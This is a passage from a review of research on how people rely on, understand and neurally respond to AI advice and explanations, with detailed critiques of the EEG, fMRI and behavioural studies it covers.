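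Accuracy improved by 20 percentage points with well-calibrated confidence labels and by 2 points with misleading ones. An automation bias index, which compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it, was 0.14 with well-calibrated labels and 0.46 with misleading ones. People also rejected right advice much more often when it was labelled low-confidence. They seem to have followed the labels rather than found the AI's errors themselves.

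The size of these effects is uncertain because every participant saw the same label on the same puzzle, and some puzzles may have made wrong advice more tempting. The index was lower for medium confidence (0.07) than for low confidence (0.14), which would be odd if the labels alone were responsible. Varying each puzzle's label between participants would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the puzzles.

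Designers can also use the AI's confidence to choose between its answer and the person's. Cohen and colleagues retrospectively applied such a rule to the puzzle answers from the group that saw probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer if its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the person's. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, entirely because the rule accepted more of the right advice. Recovery from wrong advice would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The rule would therefore have reduced underreliance but slightly increased overreliance. The researchers have not tested it on new participants.

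### When the advice appears

Another approach is to have people think before they see the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures such as a forced wait reduced overreliance but also made people accept correct advice less often. Kokje and colleagues had people judge whether two photographs showed the same face, and tested three ways of delaying information. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

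In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's advice. They did so for only 27% of the pairs, and it seems mostly when they were unsure. They followed the advice they requested more often than advice that appeared automatically. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but missed some of its corrections, and overall accuracy was about the same.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could also request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested the score for 13% of the pairs, and on those pairs they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. People apparently asked for advice when they were undecided and for the score when they already doubted the advice. The score did not improve overall accuracy either.

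In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the advice only if they disagreed with it. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly higher than the AI's but not significantly higher than when advice was shown from the start. When they had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept it 84% of the time, an RSR of 0.84.

Yet the people who answered first ended up with more errors on the pairs that the AI got wrong. According to the published percentages, people who saw the advice from the start agreed with the AI on 28% of these pairs. Those who answered first agreed with it on 38%, including 26% where they had already made the same mistake on their own and 12% where they switched to the AI's answer. RSR leaves out the shared mistakes, and this procedure didn't give people who made them a second look at the faces. The comparison uses only nine pairs of faces, but it shows how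 advice that appears only after a disagreement can lower overreliance without lowering the number of errors.

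## Comprehension of explanations and its traces in brain recordings

Most of the experiments on explanations did not test whether participants understood the explanations. Several research groups have looked for signs of comprehension in the EEG. Their results are hard to judge without knowing what each group means by "understanding" and how a researcher could check it without a brain recording.

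### Four kinds of understanding

Suppose a bank's AI refuses a loan to anyone whose monthly repayments exceed 40% of their monthly income, unless they own a home. It refuses one applicant and gives the explanation "debt is 45% of income".

Ease of reading is how little work it takes to read the explanation, and five short words are easy to read whatever they mean. The sense of understanding is the reader's feeling of having understood. A reader may have this feeling but take "debt" to mean everything the applicant owes. That reader has not comprehended the explanation, and will wrongly expect a refusal for an applicant who owes a lot but repays little each month. Understanding the AI model requires more than comprehending the explanation, because even a reader who interprets the sentence correctly doesn't learn from it that home owners are exempt.

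| Kind of understanding | Test | Someone who passes this test but fails another |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | rate how easy the explanation is to read | reads the sentence effortlessly but doesn't feel they know why the loan was refused |
| Sense of understanding | rate how well they understand it | is sure of the meaning but mispredicts the AI's next answer |
| Comprehension of the explanation | predict the AI's next answer | expects refusals above 40% but doesn't know that owning a home would change the answer |
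| Understanding of the AI model | predict the answer after a changed input, such as the same applicant with a house | knows the whole rule but can't tell that this refusal was a mistake |

Catching a wrong answer is the most important test for overreliance, but it also depends on knowledge of the task. A loan officer who knows that the applicant is about to start a much better-paid job may see that the refusal is a mistake without reading the explanation.

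Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, similarly distinguish knowing what the model will answer, knowing what the right answer is and knowing when the model is wrong. They conclude that explanations can improve the first kind of knowledge without any assumptions about what people already know or believe, but can improve the other two only if people bring their own intuitions. This fits the biography experiment, in which highlighted words seemed to help only readers who could already tell a surgeon's biography from a professor's.

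Ratings are the easiest test of comprehension to run. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of AI that marks brief arousals in sleep recordings, every participant rated the explanations completely understandable. Because they all gave the top rating, the ratings can't distinguish participants who understood the explanations from those who only thought they did.

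Even ratings of the same kind of explanation can conflict. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) covers several kinds of explanation for loan decisions, including counterfactual ones, which state what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Six participants found these helpful and easy to read, yet people who received them reported understanding the explanation less well than people who were shown which features had influenced the decision. One participant called an explanation very helpful but hard to trust without knowing how the AI worked, which suggests that a person can grasp an explanation without understanding the model.

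People can feel confident without understanding an explanation. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites evidence that explanations can make people more confident in an AI's answers without making their judgements more accurate, and Cohen and colleagues found the same effect in students solving pattern puzzles.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a prediction test in detail. Participants see a series of measurements over time, with a heatmap marking the points on which a simulated AI based its classification. They then predict whether the AI will choose class A or class B. They get feedback on 20 training trials and none on the 20 test trials. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more test trials right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is fairly good evidence that a person can use the heatmaps.

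*Conversational Explanations* (2025) instead asked participants to pick the best of several models from the models' explanations, and recorded this choice separately from participants' ratings of their own comprehension.

A prediction test needs a suitable baseline. If an AI names objects correctly 80% of the time, a person who ignores the explanations and names each object correctly will match the AI's answer 80% of the time.

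### Explanation as a change in expectations

People do seem to predict an AI's answers from their own. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, define understanding an AI as expecting it to do what it actually does. Before seeing an explanation, people expect the AI to answer as they would. They then compare its saliency map with the map they themselves would draw to justify each possible answer, and shift their expectation towards the answer that fits best. Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule:

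P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)

Here x is the picture, e is the saliency map and c is a possible answer. P(c | x) is how likely the person thinks it is, before seeing the map, that the AI chose c, and P(c | e, x) is how likely they think it is afterwards. The sum runs over all the answers on offer. The remaining term measures how well the map fits the answer:

p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − s))

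The similarity s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI's map matches the one the person would draw for c. A larger λ means people react more strongly to differences between the maps.

Suppose a photograph shows a bird on a fence, and a viewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI answered "bird" and a 20% chance that it answered "fence". The AI's map mostly highlights the fence. It has a similarity of 0.3 to the viewer's map for "bird" and 0.8 to the viewer's map for "fence". If λ is 4, the AI's map fits "fence" exp(4 × (0.8 − 0.3)), or about 7.4, times as well as it fits "bird". The viewer's odds for "fence" therefore rise from 1:4 to about 7.4:4, a probability of 65%.

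In the earlier example of a dog mistaken for a cat, the viewer would draw nearly the same map for both answers, because both are about the animal. The two similarities are then equal, so the map has no effect.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images, of which the AI had misclassified 59. Participants chose which of two labels the AI had given. One of the two was always the image's true label. One group of 41 people saw only the images, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. Other participants drew their own maps by marking the regions they considered important for each label.

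Without saliency maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, as if they expected the AI to classify the images as they did. With maps, people's predictions were about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The maps lowered accuracy on 33 of the 89 images. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86), though part of this correlation comes from the expectations measured without maps. The theory also predicted the answers significantly more accurately than those expectations did alone, which is better evidence for it.

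Even after a gain of 14 points, people are still poor at predicting the AI's errors. If they chose the true label at least as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, they predicted its wrong answers 27% to 41% of the time without maps. With maps, they would predict 41% to 55% of them, compared with 50% by guessing.

The task also differs from taking advice. Participants didn't see the AI's answer, so the map helped them work out what it was. Someone taking advice can already see the answer and needs to judge whether it is right. A map that shifts their expectation from "bird" to "fence" adds little once they can see that the AI answered "fence". This may be why saliency maps can help people predict an AI's answers without reducing overreliance.

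### A heatmap for air traffic controllers

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) used EEG to test whether an explanation lowers controllers' mental workload. They recruited 11 experts and 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The experts were mostly instructors and had an average of 15 years' experience. The students had almost finished their training.

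In a realistic simulator, a genetic algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. This kind of algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best ones. Controllers saw its proposal in two forms. The bare solution showed the new routes, the orders to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heatmap also used the other routes the algorithm had tried, and coloured each aircraft's possible changes of course green if they kept it at least 7 nautical miles from the others and red if they did not.

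Unlike a saliency map, this heatmap shows what would happen if the controller chose another route, so a controller can use it to see why the AI proposed a left turn and whether a right turn would also be safe. In that respect it resembles the drawn routes in the maze experiments. But it also does part of the controller's own work by marking the safe areas, which are useful even to a controller who ignores the AI's proposal.

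Controllers wore a headset with five electrodes over the front of the head and three over the parietal region. The researchers used the recordings to calculate the ratio of frontal theta to parietal alpha power. Each controller completed two scenarios with each display. The first was a warm-up, so the comparison uses only the second.

The workload index was lower with the heatmap (F(1,19) = 5.221, p = 0.034, eta squared = 0.016). Eta squared is the share of all variation in the index that the heatmap accounted for, here 1.6%. It is small mainly because differences between controllers accounted for about 90% of the variation. (The results table calls the 0.016 partial eta squared, but that measure leaves out stable differences between people and would be about 0.22.) The published sums of squares imply that the index fell by an average of half a standard deviation of the individual changes.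 If those changes followed a bell curve, the index fell in about seven out of ten controllers and rose in the rest.

The evidence for the drop is modest. Cartocci and colleagues compared the two displays on four outcomes.

| Outcome | Heatmap vs bare solution |
|---|---|
| Workload index | lower, p = 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool | higher, p = 0.048 |
| EEG index of acceptance | no significant difference, p = 0.070 |
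| Expected effect on work performance | no significant difference, p = 0.620 |

The simplest correction for testing four outcomes would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and none of the results would meet it. The acceptance index compares alpha power over the left and right sides of the forehead, on the theory that the left side is more active when something attracts people.

Blinks could also have contributed to the drop. If the researchers' correction left some of the blink signal in the recording, fewer blinks in front of the busier display could have lowered the apparent theta power and therefore the index.

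In interviews, the experts preferred the bare solution, which they found simple and close to the tools they already used. The students generally preferred the heatmap. The experts warned that the heatmap could clutter the display and hide critical information. Controllers also worried that it could fix their attention on one part of the screen, and considered it more useful for training and planning than for live traffic.

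The EEG index, however, fell by almost the same amount in experts and students (interaction p = 0.939), although a comparison of 11 people with 10 could easily miss a difference. The heatmap may have made the experts' work easier even though they disliked it, or the index may have fallen for some other reason.

After each scenario, controllers rated on a five-point scale whether they agreed with the AI's solution and how comprehensible it was. The article does not report the comprehensibility ratings. They would have measured only how well controllers felt they understood, because controllers did not have to predict the algorithm's next solution or say what it would do if one aircraft flew faster.

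The experiment did not test reliance on wrong advice. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on accuracy, errors or speed, so they can't tell whether the heatmap improved anyone's decisions. They declare no commercial or financial conflicts of interest. Some of them work for the companies BrainSigns and Deepblue, and European research programmes paid for the work.

### What lower workload could mean

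Cartocci and colleagues interpret the lower index as a sign that the heatmap clarified the AI's recommendations. But the index should also drop if controllers barely looked at the heatmap or stopped checking the AI.

| What the controller does | Why workload could fall | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| understands the heatmap | sees quickly why the proposed turn is safe | correct predictions of the AI's solution to a new conflict |
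| skims it | notices some green and moves on | short viewing times and wrong answers about details |
| defers to the AI | assumes that a system with such a detailed display must be right | acceptance of a deliberately wrong solution |
| solves the conflict with it | reads a safe route off the green area | good routes even when the AI's own proposal is hidden |

Controllers may realistically skim an explanation. In an exploratory analysis, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that how much attention people paid to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. A controller who already agrees with the proposed route has little reason to study the heatmap.

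*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), which Cartocci and colleagues cite, found that air traffic control officers (ATCOs) need explanations mainly when they disagree with the AI or have to document a decision. When the AI does what they expected, an explanation may be unnecessary and may even add to their load. Averaging the EEG over a whole scenario mixes these situations, so it would be more informative to compare moments when the controller agreed with the AI with moments when they did not.

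Deference would be the most dangerous explanation, and the interviews give some reason to suspect it. Some controllers, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the AI proposed something different. This doubt can be useful if the AI is right, but if the AI is wrong, a controller who gives up a good solution without checking will probably also have a low workload.

Adding one wrong solution per scenario would have helped separate these cases. If controllers rejected it more often with the heatmap and the index still fell, the heatmap would probably have made checking easier. If they accepted it more often, the lower workload would look more like deference.

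Explanations do not always change workload. For a master's thesis, *Effects of Cognitive Load in Human-AI Requirements Engineering* (2025), Praveen and Sasvihalli asked 61 people to rank planned software features with AI help explained in text, bar charts or confidence scores. Task complexity affected the effort people reported, but the explanation format had no clear effect. The formats people preferred did not generally make them more accurate.

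### An early study of interactive explanations

The idea of using EEG to evaluate explanations is several years older. In *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload Through Interactive Process* (2020, preprint 2019), Kim, Koh and colleagues recorded EEG from 24 people using a film recommender. For each film, the system showed how strongly features such as genre and actors had counted towards the recommendation. Half of the participants could correct these weights with sliders, for example if horror mattered less to them than the system assumed. The other half could only click "like" or "dislike".

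Kim and colleagues scored each participant's understanding. Participants marked each of ten explanations as correct (+1) or incorrect (−1) and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. The researchers multiplied the two numbers for each explanation and added up the results, so totals could range from −90 to +90. This score measures agreement more than understanding. Someone who sees that the system recommended a film because it wrongly treats them as a horror fan has understood the explanation, but will mark it as incorrect and may score −9 for it.

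The researchers then combined the total with the number of recommendations that the participant liked to get what they call explanatory efficacy:

efficacy = number of likes × 1/(1 + exp(−90 × total))

With the published constant of 90, the fraction is practically 1 for any total of at least 1 and practically 0 for any total of −1 or less. Efficacy is then the number of likes for everyone who agreed with the explanations on balance. If the constant is a misprint and the researchers divided the total by 90 instead, understanding would count for more but would still be a measure of agreement.

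By this measure, people with sliders ended up with higher efficacy, and they reported that the task became less demanding over time. Kim and colleagues consider whether these users had low workload because they were overwhelmed and had given up, but reject this explanation because people who reported lower mental demand also rated their own performance higher. That argument is weak, since someone who enjoys the recommendations may rate their performance highly without having thought much about the weights.

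EEG power differed between the groups, and in the slider group the left hemisphere was more active than the right. The researchers link this to positive feelings and analytical thought. But they analysed the 30 seconds before and after participants asked for new recommendations, a period that probably included the slider movements. The left hemisphere controls the right hand, so some of the difference may have come from using the mouse.

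The EEG was also only weakly correlated with efficacy within individuals. At the electrode with the strongest average correlation, the average was −0.17, and participants ranged from −0.61 to 0.43. A classifier that sorted single trials into low, medium and high efficacy reached an F1 score of up to 0.635 (1 is perfect). Because the efficacy score depended so heavily on likes, the classifier may have detected whether people were enjoying their recommendations.

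### False descriptions that readers caught or missed

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, used a much clearer behavioural test. In each trial, the 27 participants saw a photograph for six seconds, read an AI-written sentence about it at one word every 0.75 seconds, and then answered whether the sentence matched the photograph. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, wrote the 120 sentences, half of which contained a hallucination, a false detail that the model had made up. Participants were right on an average of 101.14 of the 120 trials, or 84.29%.

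The researchers measured event-related potentials to individual words and sorted the words into three groups: false words that participants caught, false words they missed and true words they accepted. This tests comprehension more directly than a workload index does, because someone can catch a false word only by understanding it and comparing it with what they remember of the picture. The N400, which is larger when a word fits its context badly, should be especially relevant. The researchers also examined the P600, a later positive wave that is often larger when readers have to reconsider what they read.

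| Time after the word appeared | Caught vs true | Caught vs missed | Missed vs true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–120 ms | larger for caught | larger for caught | no significant difference |
| 120–280 ms | larger for caught | larger for caught | no significant difference |
| 280–550 ms (N400) | larger for caught | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| 550–750 ms (P600) | larger for caught | larger for caught | no significant difference |

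Brain responses to errors that people caught differed from responses to errors they missed, but the N400 did not differ significantly. Each difference appeared only over some parts of the scalp.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may have registered the conflict subconsciously even when they missed the error. The N400 data do not support this well. Over the central region, where the N400 effect was strongest, the difference between caught and missed errors fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.057), but that doesn't show that the brain responded to both in the same way. The difference between missed errors and true words was far from significant even before correction (p = 0.56). If anything, missed errors looked more like true words than like caught errors.

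The main weakness is the small number of missed errors. The paper does not report how many of these trials went into the average, but the published accuracy for each type of error implies that participants caught about 88% of the 60 false sentences, or about 53 per person, and missed about seven. Most of their other mistakes must have been rejections of true sentences, about 12 per person. Two participants made only eight mistakes in the whole experiment, so they may have missed just two or three errors each.

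An average of seven responses is very noisy. If the background activity is 10 millionths of a volt, averaging seven trials reduces it to about 3.8 millionths, and averaging 53 reduces it to about 1.4. Zhu and colleagues calculated that with 27 people they would probably have detected any medium or large difference between missed errors and true words, and they conclude that none exists. But "medium" is relative to the variation in the data, which includes this noise. With the figures above, a real difference would have to be nearly 2 millionths of a volt in every participant to count as medium. The study could easily have failed to detect a smaller response to missed errors.

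The same shortage affects the classifiers trained on the EEG. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other, where 0.5 is chance. The best classifier separated caught errors from true words with an AUC of 0.94 within individual participants. Performance was close to chance at separating missed errors from true words, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that EEG reveals an error only when the reader has recognised it.

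Yet the classifiers also failed to separate caught errors from missed ones. If caught errors look very different from true words and missed errors look just like true words, caught and missed errors should be easy to tell apart. In the additional results, one classifier labelled every false word as caught, and several labelled every missed error as a true word. The classifiers were probably trained on too few missed errors to learn what distinguishes them, so their failure is weak evidence about whether the brain responded to them.

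Other differences between caught and missed errors may have contributed. Participants did not miss errors at random, so the missed words were probably subtler and may have differed in length or frequency. The earliest responses, at 50 to 120 milliseconds, are sensitive to visual features and attention. A participant whose mind had wandered would show a weaker early response and be more likely to miss the error. The later responses to caught errors may partly reflect the decision to answer "no", because participants were looking for false words.

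Even a clean N400 result could show only that a reader noticed a word that clashed with the photograph, not that they knew why the model had made the mistake or when it would make another. If an explanation is fluent but wrong and the reader doesn't know the facts, no word will clash with anything, whether they read carefully or skim.

To test for brain responses to unnoticed errors, researchers would need each person to miss many more errors. They could use subtler errors, for instance, or show the photographs more briefly. They could also compare responses to the same false word between people who caught it and people who missed it, which would remove the effect of differences between words.

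### The missing fMRI evidence

There appear to be no published fMRI studies of people reading explanations of AI advice, so it is unknown which brain regions respond differently when someone understands such an explanation than when they only think they do.

The nearest work is on related tasks. Ge and Han (2008), in *Distinct Neurocognitive Strategies for Comprehensions of Human and Artificial Intelligence*, scanned people while they worked out the reasoning of other people or of computers. Reasoning about people, but not about computers, increased activity in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, and reduced it in part of the prefrontal cortex. This suggests that people take the perspective of another person but not of a machine. Yang and colleagues assume that people model an AI much as they model another person, which may conflict with this finding. But the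 computers of 2008 did not produce explanations in fluent prose, so the result might differ for today's chatbots.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (xAI) in neuromarketing/consumer neuroscience* (Marques dos Santos and Marques dos Santos, 2024) uses explainable AI methods to analyse fMRI data on brand preferences, but the participants did not have to understand an explanation.

People can read whole texts in a scanner. In *Differential brain mechanisms during reading human vs. machine translated fiction and news*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave people naturally presented articles that experts or Google Translate had translated into Chinese. A similar experiment could use correct and subtly wrong AI explanations, and ask participants after each one to predict what the model would answer if one detail changed.

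## Brain responses to AI advice, agreement and error

Few researchers have recorded brain activity while people read explanations of AI advice, but many have recorded the brain's response to the advice itself. Most of them wanted to measure trust without interrupting people with questionnaires, but the signals they found could also reflect reliance or surprise. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Surprise is a reaction to an unexpected event, and people often don't expect an answer that differs from their own.

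A driver whose navigation app tells her to leave the motorway early may be surprised because she trusts the app and it has never done this before. To show that a brain signal varies with trust, researchers would have to find that the signal differs between people who trust an AI more and people who trust it less, even when both groups find the AI's answers equally unexpected and act on them equally often.

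### Disagreement about faces

Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, recorded EEG from 34 people who judged whether 560 faces were real or AI-generated. Participants had two seconds to press a key. An icon of a person then showed their answer, in blue for "real" or yellow for "fake", and 0.3 seconds later a robot icon showed the AI's answer in the same colours. The AI was simulated, and in every block of 28 faces it agreed with the participant on 21 and disagreed on 7, chosen at random.

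Participants could not change their answers, so the experiment did not measure reliance. After each block, they rated the AI's reliability from 0% to 100%, and the researchers used this rating as their measure of trust.

The researchers compared event-related potentials, measured in microvolts (millionths of a volt), after disagreement and agreement. The P3a and P3b are an earlier and a later part of the P3 wave.

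| Wave | Time after the AI's answer | Disagreement minus agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 200–360 ms | −1.34 | −2.48 to −0.09 |
| P3a | 404–536 ms | 1.83 | −0.15 to 4.19 |
| P3b | 532–752 ms | 3.08 | 1.14 to 4.94 |

Roeder and colleagues interpret the N2 as the detection of conflict, the P3a as a shift of attention and the P3b as evaluation of the outcome. The evidence is strongest for the P3b difference. The P3a difference passed the researchers' main significance test, which detects effects that extend across neighbouring electrodes and time points, but its interval includes zero.

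The AI also agreed three times as often as it disagreed, and the rarity of disagreement alone could enlarge the P3. Testing an AI that disagreed on 75% of the faces would separate the two explanations, because if the P3b responds to rarity, it should then be larger when the AI agrees.

The colours of the icons cause another problem. The N2 effect appeared mainly after participants had answered "fake" (−1.74 microvolts at 360 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 after "real"). The later positive effect appeared mainly after "real" (2.36 microvolts at 484 milliseconds, compared with 0.07 after "fake"). Roeder and colleagues conclude that the response to the AI depends on the person's own judgement. But when both sides have only two possible answers, this comparison reduces to something simpler. Let RF be the response when the person says "real" and the AI says "fake", and so on:

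(RF − RR) − (FR − FF) = (RF + FF) − (RR + FR)

The right-hand side compares all trials on which the AI's answer was "fake" with all trials on which it was "real", so it also compares yellow robots with blue ones. Whatever the participant had answered, the result could come from the colour or from the word "fake" being more striking.

The brain signal associated with trust ratings appeared before the AI answered, while participants were still looking at the face. About half a second before the robot icon appeared, 25 participants showed more positive activity at an electrode near the front of the head in blocks after which their rating of the AI rose, and 9 showed the opposite. These counts probably overstate how consistent the effect was, because the researchers took them from the type of trial with the strongest effect.

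Roeder and colleagues suggest that people's confidence in their own judgements carried over into their opinion of the AI. This is plausible because the AI agreed with participants equally often in every block, so they had no reason to change their rating of it based on its record. But participants did not rate their confidence, and changes in alertness between blocks might have affected both the EEG and the ratings.

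### The reviewers' objections

eLife published the preprint in December 2025 together with three reviews and Roeder and colleagues' provisional reply. That version is unrevised, and the authors promise further analyses. The journal's assessment calls the study useful but its theoretical framework and design incomplete.

All three reviewers doubted that the task involved real collaboration with an AI, and two of them pointed to the participants' accuracy, which was 50%, the level expected from guessing. People who press keys at random have no judgement for an AI to contradict. The authors reply that nobody can tell these faces apart and that participants' comments in interviews after the experiment showed they took the task seriously. (According to the methods section, the researchers had picked the faces that people in an earlier study identified most accurately, so they do not seem to have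 been aiming for an impossible task.)

The scores give some support to the paper's interpretation. If everyone had guessed on 560 faces, the standard deviation of the scores would have been about 2 percentage points. The published figure is 50% ± 6%. If the 6% is a standard deviation, some people did consistently better than chance and others consistently worse, which suggests that they used visible features of the faces but that these were often misleading.

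Another objection is that the disagreements were uninformative. The simulated AI ignored the face, so it was right about half the time whether it agreed or not, and participants could learn nothing from it about their own accuracy. Roeder and colleagues accept this but argue that it matters little as long as participants believed the AI made independent judgements, as they had been told. This is a reasonable defence of the results on surprise, since a false belief can produce real surprise. It is less convincing for trust, because participants couldn't have learned when this AI deserved to be trusted. The ratings therefore can't show whether a brain signal follows well-founded trust.

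One reviewer also criticised the study for lacking a non-AI comparison. The same waves might follow disagreement from another person, or any uncertain feedback. The authors reply that earlier experiments found similar responses to human and machine performance, and that another condition would have lengthened a two-hour session. But if the responses are similar, they are not specific to trust in AI.

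### Watching a machine make mistakes

Participants could not tell from the faces whether the AI was right. Older experiments used tasks in which the AI's errors were obvious. About 50 milliseconds after people press the wrong key in a fast task, a negative wave called the error-related negativity appears over the front of the head. A positive wave, the error positivity, follows at 200 to 300 milliseconds. Weaker versions of both can appear when people watch someone else make a mistake.

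*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) built on a 2018 experiment by De Visser and others, in which people watched a simulated algorithm indicate the direction of arrows. The algorithm was right 60% or 90% of the time, and the researchers told participants that either experts or novices had built it. What participants were told about its makers had no effect on the EEG.

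In the newer experiment, 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States saw a white S or H, followed by the algorithm's answer as a yellow letter. If the letters differed, the algorithm was wrong. The algorithm was again right 60% or 90% of the time. Participants only watched, except when they were occasionally asked whether the last answer had been right. They answered at least 93% of these questions correctly on average. After each block, they rated their trust from 1 to 5.

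The two experiments disagree about which wave responds to what.

| Wave | De Visser and others | Stites and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity | larger for errors, whatever the algorithm's reliability | no difference between errors and right answers |
| Error positivity | larger for errors; larger with the 90% algorithm; larger in people with more trust | larger for errors; no link to reliability or trust |
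| Late positive wave (500–700 ms) | not reported | larger for errors, mainly with the 90% algorithm; smaller in people with more trust in one of four blocks |

The late positive wave resembles the P3b in the face experiment. The algorithm with 90% reliability made 16 mistakes in 160 trials, while the other made 64, so its mistakes were rarer and also came from a more trustworthy source. Stites and colleagues think that participants' brains treated the mistakes more like rare targets than like errors.

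The two experiments found opposite relationships between trust and the brain's response to errors. In the 2018 experiment, people with more trust had a larger response to the algorithm's errors, which the researchers interpreted as the errors standing out more. In the newer experiment, people with more trust had a smaller response (r = −0.49), which could mean that they attended less to errors. Both interpretations are plausible, but the designers of a device that inferred trust from EEG would need to know which one applied.

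The evidence for the newer correlation is also weaker than it looks. Stites and colleagues report p = 0.032 after correcting for multiple tests within each wave. A correlation of this size in 24 people has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.016, so they seem to have corrected for two tests, although they ran four per wave. Correcting for four would give p of about 0.06.

In another part of the experiment, trust changed without a reliable change in the EEG. In some blocks, the algorithm was better at one letter than the other. In the 60% version, for example, it was right on 80% of one letter and 40% of the other. Participants rated it as clearly more trustworthy on the better letter, but none of the three waves differed reliably between errors on the two letters, although errors on the better letter were half as common as right answers on the worse one.

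The researchers had told half the participants in advance which letter the algorithm was better at. This had no significant effect on the waves or the ratings, and Stites and colleagues conclude that people learn to trust a system by watching it rather than from written descriptions. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The description also told participants only what they could see for themselves during the block. An explanation might matter more if it told people about errors they could not otherwise recognise.

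Other studies of trust in automation also disagree on where the signal is. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (Hopko and Mehta, 2021) reviewed eleven of them, mostly EEG studies. Some participants played investment games with an AI partner, while others used a system that detected obstacles on the road or asked a computer for help in a quiz. Several studies list the electrode at the top of the head as a significant site, but one lists only sites at the sides and further back, and another lists sites across much of the forehead. The review included only studies that named the locations linked to trust, so experiments that found no link are missing. The tasks also differed in much more than trust, so the locations may vary partly because of what participants were looking at and doing.

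### fMRI studies of taking advice

People in these EEG experiments couldn't act on the AI's answer, but participants in *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2016) could act on the advice they received. The researchers scanned 24 people while they searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife. Half received advice from a supposed human expert and half from a supposed expert machine. In each trial, they read the advice ("search" or "clear"), looked at the bag for four seconds, accepted or rejected the advice and found out whether they had been right. They started with $40 and lost 30 cents for each mistake.

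The advice was right for 60% of the bags, but the way it was wrong made it even less useful than this suggests.

| Bag | Advice | Share of bags |
|---|---|---|
| knife | search | 50% |
| no knife | search | 40% |
| no knife | clear | 10% |

The advice "clear" was always right. "Search" was right in 50 of 90 cases, or 56%, only slightly above the 50% of all bags that contained a knife. Participants did worse than ten people who had searched the bags without advice. The bad advice may have misled the participants, but those ten people were in a separate experiment, so the scanner and other differences may also have contributed.

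Both groups accepted right advice more often than wrong advice. Over time, the group with the human adviser became more reluctant to accept wrong advice than the group with the machine adviser. Goodyear and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They report p = 0.040 for the difference between the groups in the second half, but the published t-value of 1.84 gives p = 0.08 in a two-sided test. The reported value would match a one-sided test, which is hard to justify when the result goes against the prediction.

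Participants had expected the human to be more reliable than the machine, and their ratings of the human fell during the experiment, so they may simply have been more disappointed in the human. Because they saw the advice before the bag, the study also couldn't measure how often they gave up their own opinion.

While participants were deciding whether to accept the advice, brain activity differed between the groups in the posterior insula (deep in the side of the brain), the precuneus, the posterior cingulate cortex, part of the left prefrontal cortex and the area where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet. During wrong advice in the first half, activity was higher with the human adviser. Goodyear and colleagues link most of these regions to judging other people's character, and the insula to sensing the body's state.

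But the groups differed in brain activity during the first half and in behaviour during the second. The researchers suggest that people with the human adviser were revising their opinion of him early on. If so, those whose brains responded most strongly should later have accepted wrong advice least often. In the article's closest test of this, the estimated strength of the connections between these regions did not correlate with how often people used the advice. With 12 people in each group, the test was likely to detect only a very strong correlation.

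A second experiment in Goodyear's (2016) doctoral thesis, *The Neural Basis of Advice Utilization During Human and Machine Agent Interactions*, used advisers that overlooked knives instead of raising false alarms. This time, people's use of advice fell more with the machine than with the human. The connectivity analysis now pointed to the lingual gyrus, a visual area, as the main source of influence during decisions, and only the precuneus appeared in both experiments' networks. The kind of error therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the adviser is a person or a machine, and neither pattern of activity can serve as a general sign of reliance on AI.

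Research on human advisers also suggests that judging advice and using it depend on partly different brain processes. In one judge-advisor experiment, evaluating advice engaged regions that are active when people think about what others are thinking. How far people then moved their own estimate correlated with activity in the amygdala if the adviser was competent, and in the visual cortex if not. *How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making* also looked separately at the moment when people use advice. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, responded differently to a difference of opinion depending on whether the adviser was an expert or a novice.

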